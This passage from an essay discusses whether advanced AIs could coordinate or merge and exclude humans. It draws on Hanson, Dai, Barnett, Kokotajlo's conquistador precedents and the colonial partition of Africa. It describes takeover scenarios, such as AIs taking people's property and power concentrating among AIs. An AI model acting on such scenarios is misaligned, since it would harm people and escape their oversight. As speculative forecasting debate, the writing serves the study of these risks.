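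Hanson has also doubted that merging would make coordination as easy as Dai expects. He has written that even agents with the same values may coordinate badly, because many other things affect coordination. Dai found this puzzling, because he thought most real coordination costs came from differences in values. Glass's game gives Hanson's view some support, because two of its best strategies refused to share with each other even though both were generous to cooperators.

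### Rivals who left outsiders out

Even without merging, AIs might compete with each other, or even fight, and still reach deals that exclude people. A commenter who agreed with Dai pointed out that European countries fought each other constantly and still divided up Africa more or less peacefully. The commenter also imagined a Native American making Hanson's argument, proposing that his tribe register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the laws and balance of power that kept peace among the Europeans. The commenter said this would have been a disastrous mistake.

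The comparison with colonial powers gives reason to doubt the assumption that AIs couldn't take people's property without weakening their own law. Colonial powers treated one another's property differently from everyone else's, and taking outsiders' land didn't make a French title to land in France any less secure. If AIs made a similar distinction between their own property and people's, taking people's property might barely raise the chance of a collapse in the 99-unit example.

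*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how small European forces conquered large regions within a few years. The Spanish in Peru took the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later fought each other for a while as they put down rebellions, but still completed their conquest in 1572. They succeeded despite being divided, partly because the people they conquered were also divided. He says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

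Native peoples didn't always lose the legal contest, though. Historians of early North America have found that settlers often claimed far more authority than they had, and that Native peoples got them to accept Native ideas of kinship and reciprocity. As a result, mixed legal systems governed much of the continent. This suggests shared law can protect outsiders as long as the stronger party still has to deal with them. So Hanson's hope looks more plausible for the period when people and robots are productive partners than for the retirement he describes.

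The European powers' cooperation also didn't last, and after dividing up Africa they went to war with each other in 1914. The commenter noticed that groups able to coordinate against weaker outsiders generally failed to make peace among themselves, and suggested that better-coordinated groups may face harder problems because their world is larger. If the same is true of AIs, people could be excluded from the AIs' deals and still be harmed by wars between AIs.

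### Whether coordination will improve gradually

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do. In online comments, he argues that this ability will improve in small steps and won't follow automatically from greater intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world to AIs when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. If he is right, AIs won't be flawlessly united while people are still in charge.

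Barnett also thinks gradual improvement would give people warning, because power would concentrate in fewer AIs slowly enough that people could notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. Like Hanson, he expects law and trade to survive among agents of unequal power, because even a strong agent usually does better working within a legal system than going to war. A group that coordinates unusually well wouldn't necessarily overthrow the system.

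Someone replied that sufficiently advanced AIs could still end up acting as one agent, even if they got there gradually. Barnett answered that the gradual route makes the problem much easier to handle. That depends on whether a gradual improvement in ability changes behaviour gradually, and Duclaux and colleagues' simulations give a reason for doubt, because cooperation in them appeared suddenly as transparency rose. If AIs behaved like those simple programs, tools for reading code could improve steadily for years with little visible effect, and then many AIs could become able to merge at about the same time.

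Pulling back would also require people to coordinate. A company whose AIs gained from working together would lose business if it stopped alone, so it would have to trust its rivals to stop too. Barnett's view is more reassuring about the near term, since current AIs can't merge and existing tools are still poor at identifying their goals.

### What still applies

AIs that solved the enforcement problem would still have to divide the gains. One forum member, noting that children fight over toys and couples argue about the dishes, thought people would cooperate more if they didn't have to bargain. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle. Large companies, for example, would do better if everyone stopped shirking and fighting over status, but nobody can enforce such a deal. He suggested that AIs able to examine their own utility functions might find it easier to use formal bargaining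 solutions, such as Nash's, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it much.

Private information could also cause problems between AIs, as it does between states. Japan couldn't prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without explaining its war plan, and an AI (A) with a secret weapon would have similar trouble proving its strength to another AI (B). One forum member proposed that B build a machine while A watches. The machine would be bound to give A a larger share if a check shows that the weapon works, so A could prove its strength and benefit from it.

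Others objected that merely saying the weapon exists gives B useful information, and that the weapon might even be a way of cheating on such commitments. The machine would also need control of both sides' resources to make its verdict binding, so A and B would have to do most of the work of merging before they could start bargaining.

Parliament's treatment of the 1707 guarantees is also still relevant, because no negotiators can foresee everything. If a successor can revise its terms, it might remove something B insisted on. If it can't, it will have to apply old terms to situations that neither maker imagined. The ability to copy software might help, because the successor could store copies of A and B and wake them to vote on a change, whereas nobody could recall the Scottish Parliament of 1707. But the copies would know only what the successor told them, and it would decide when to wake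 them.
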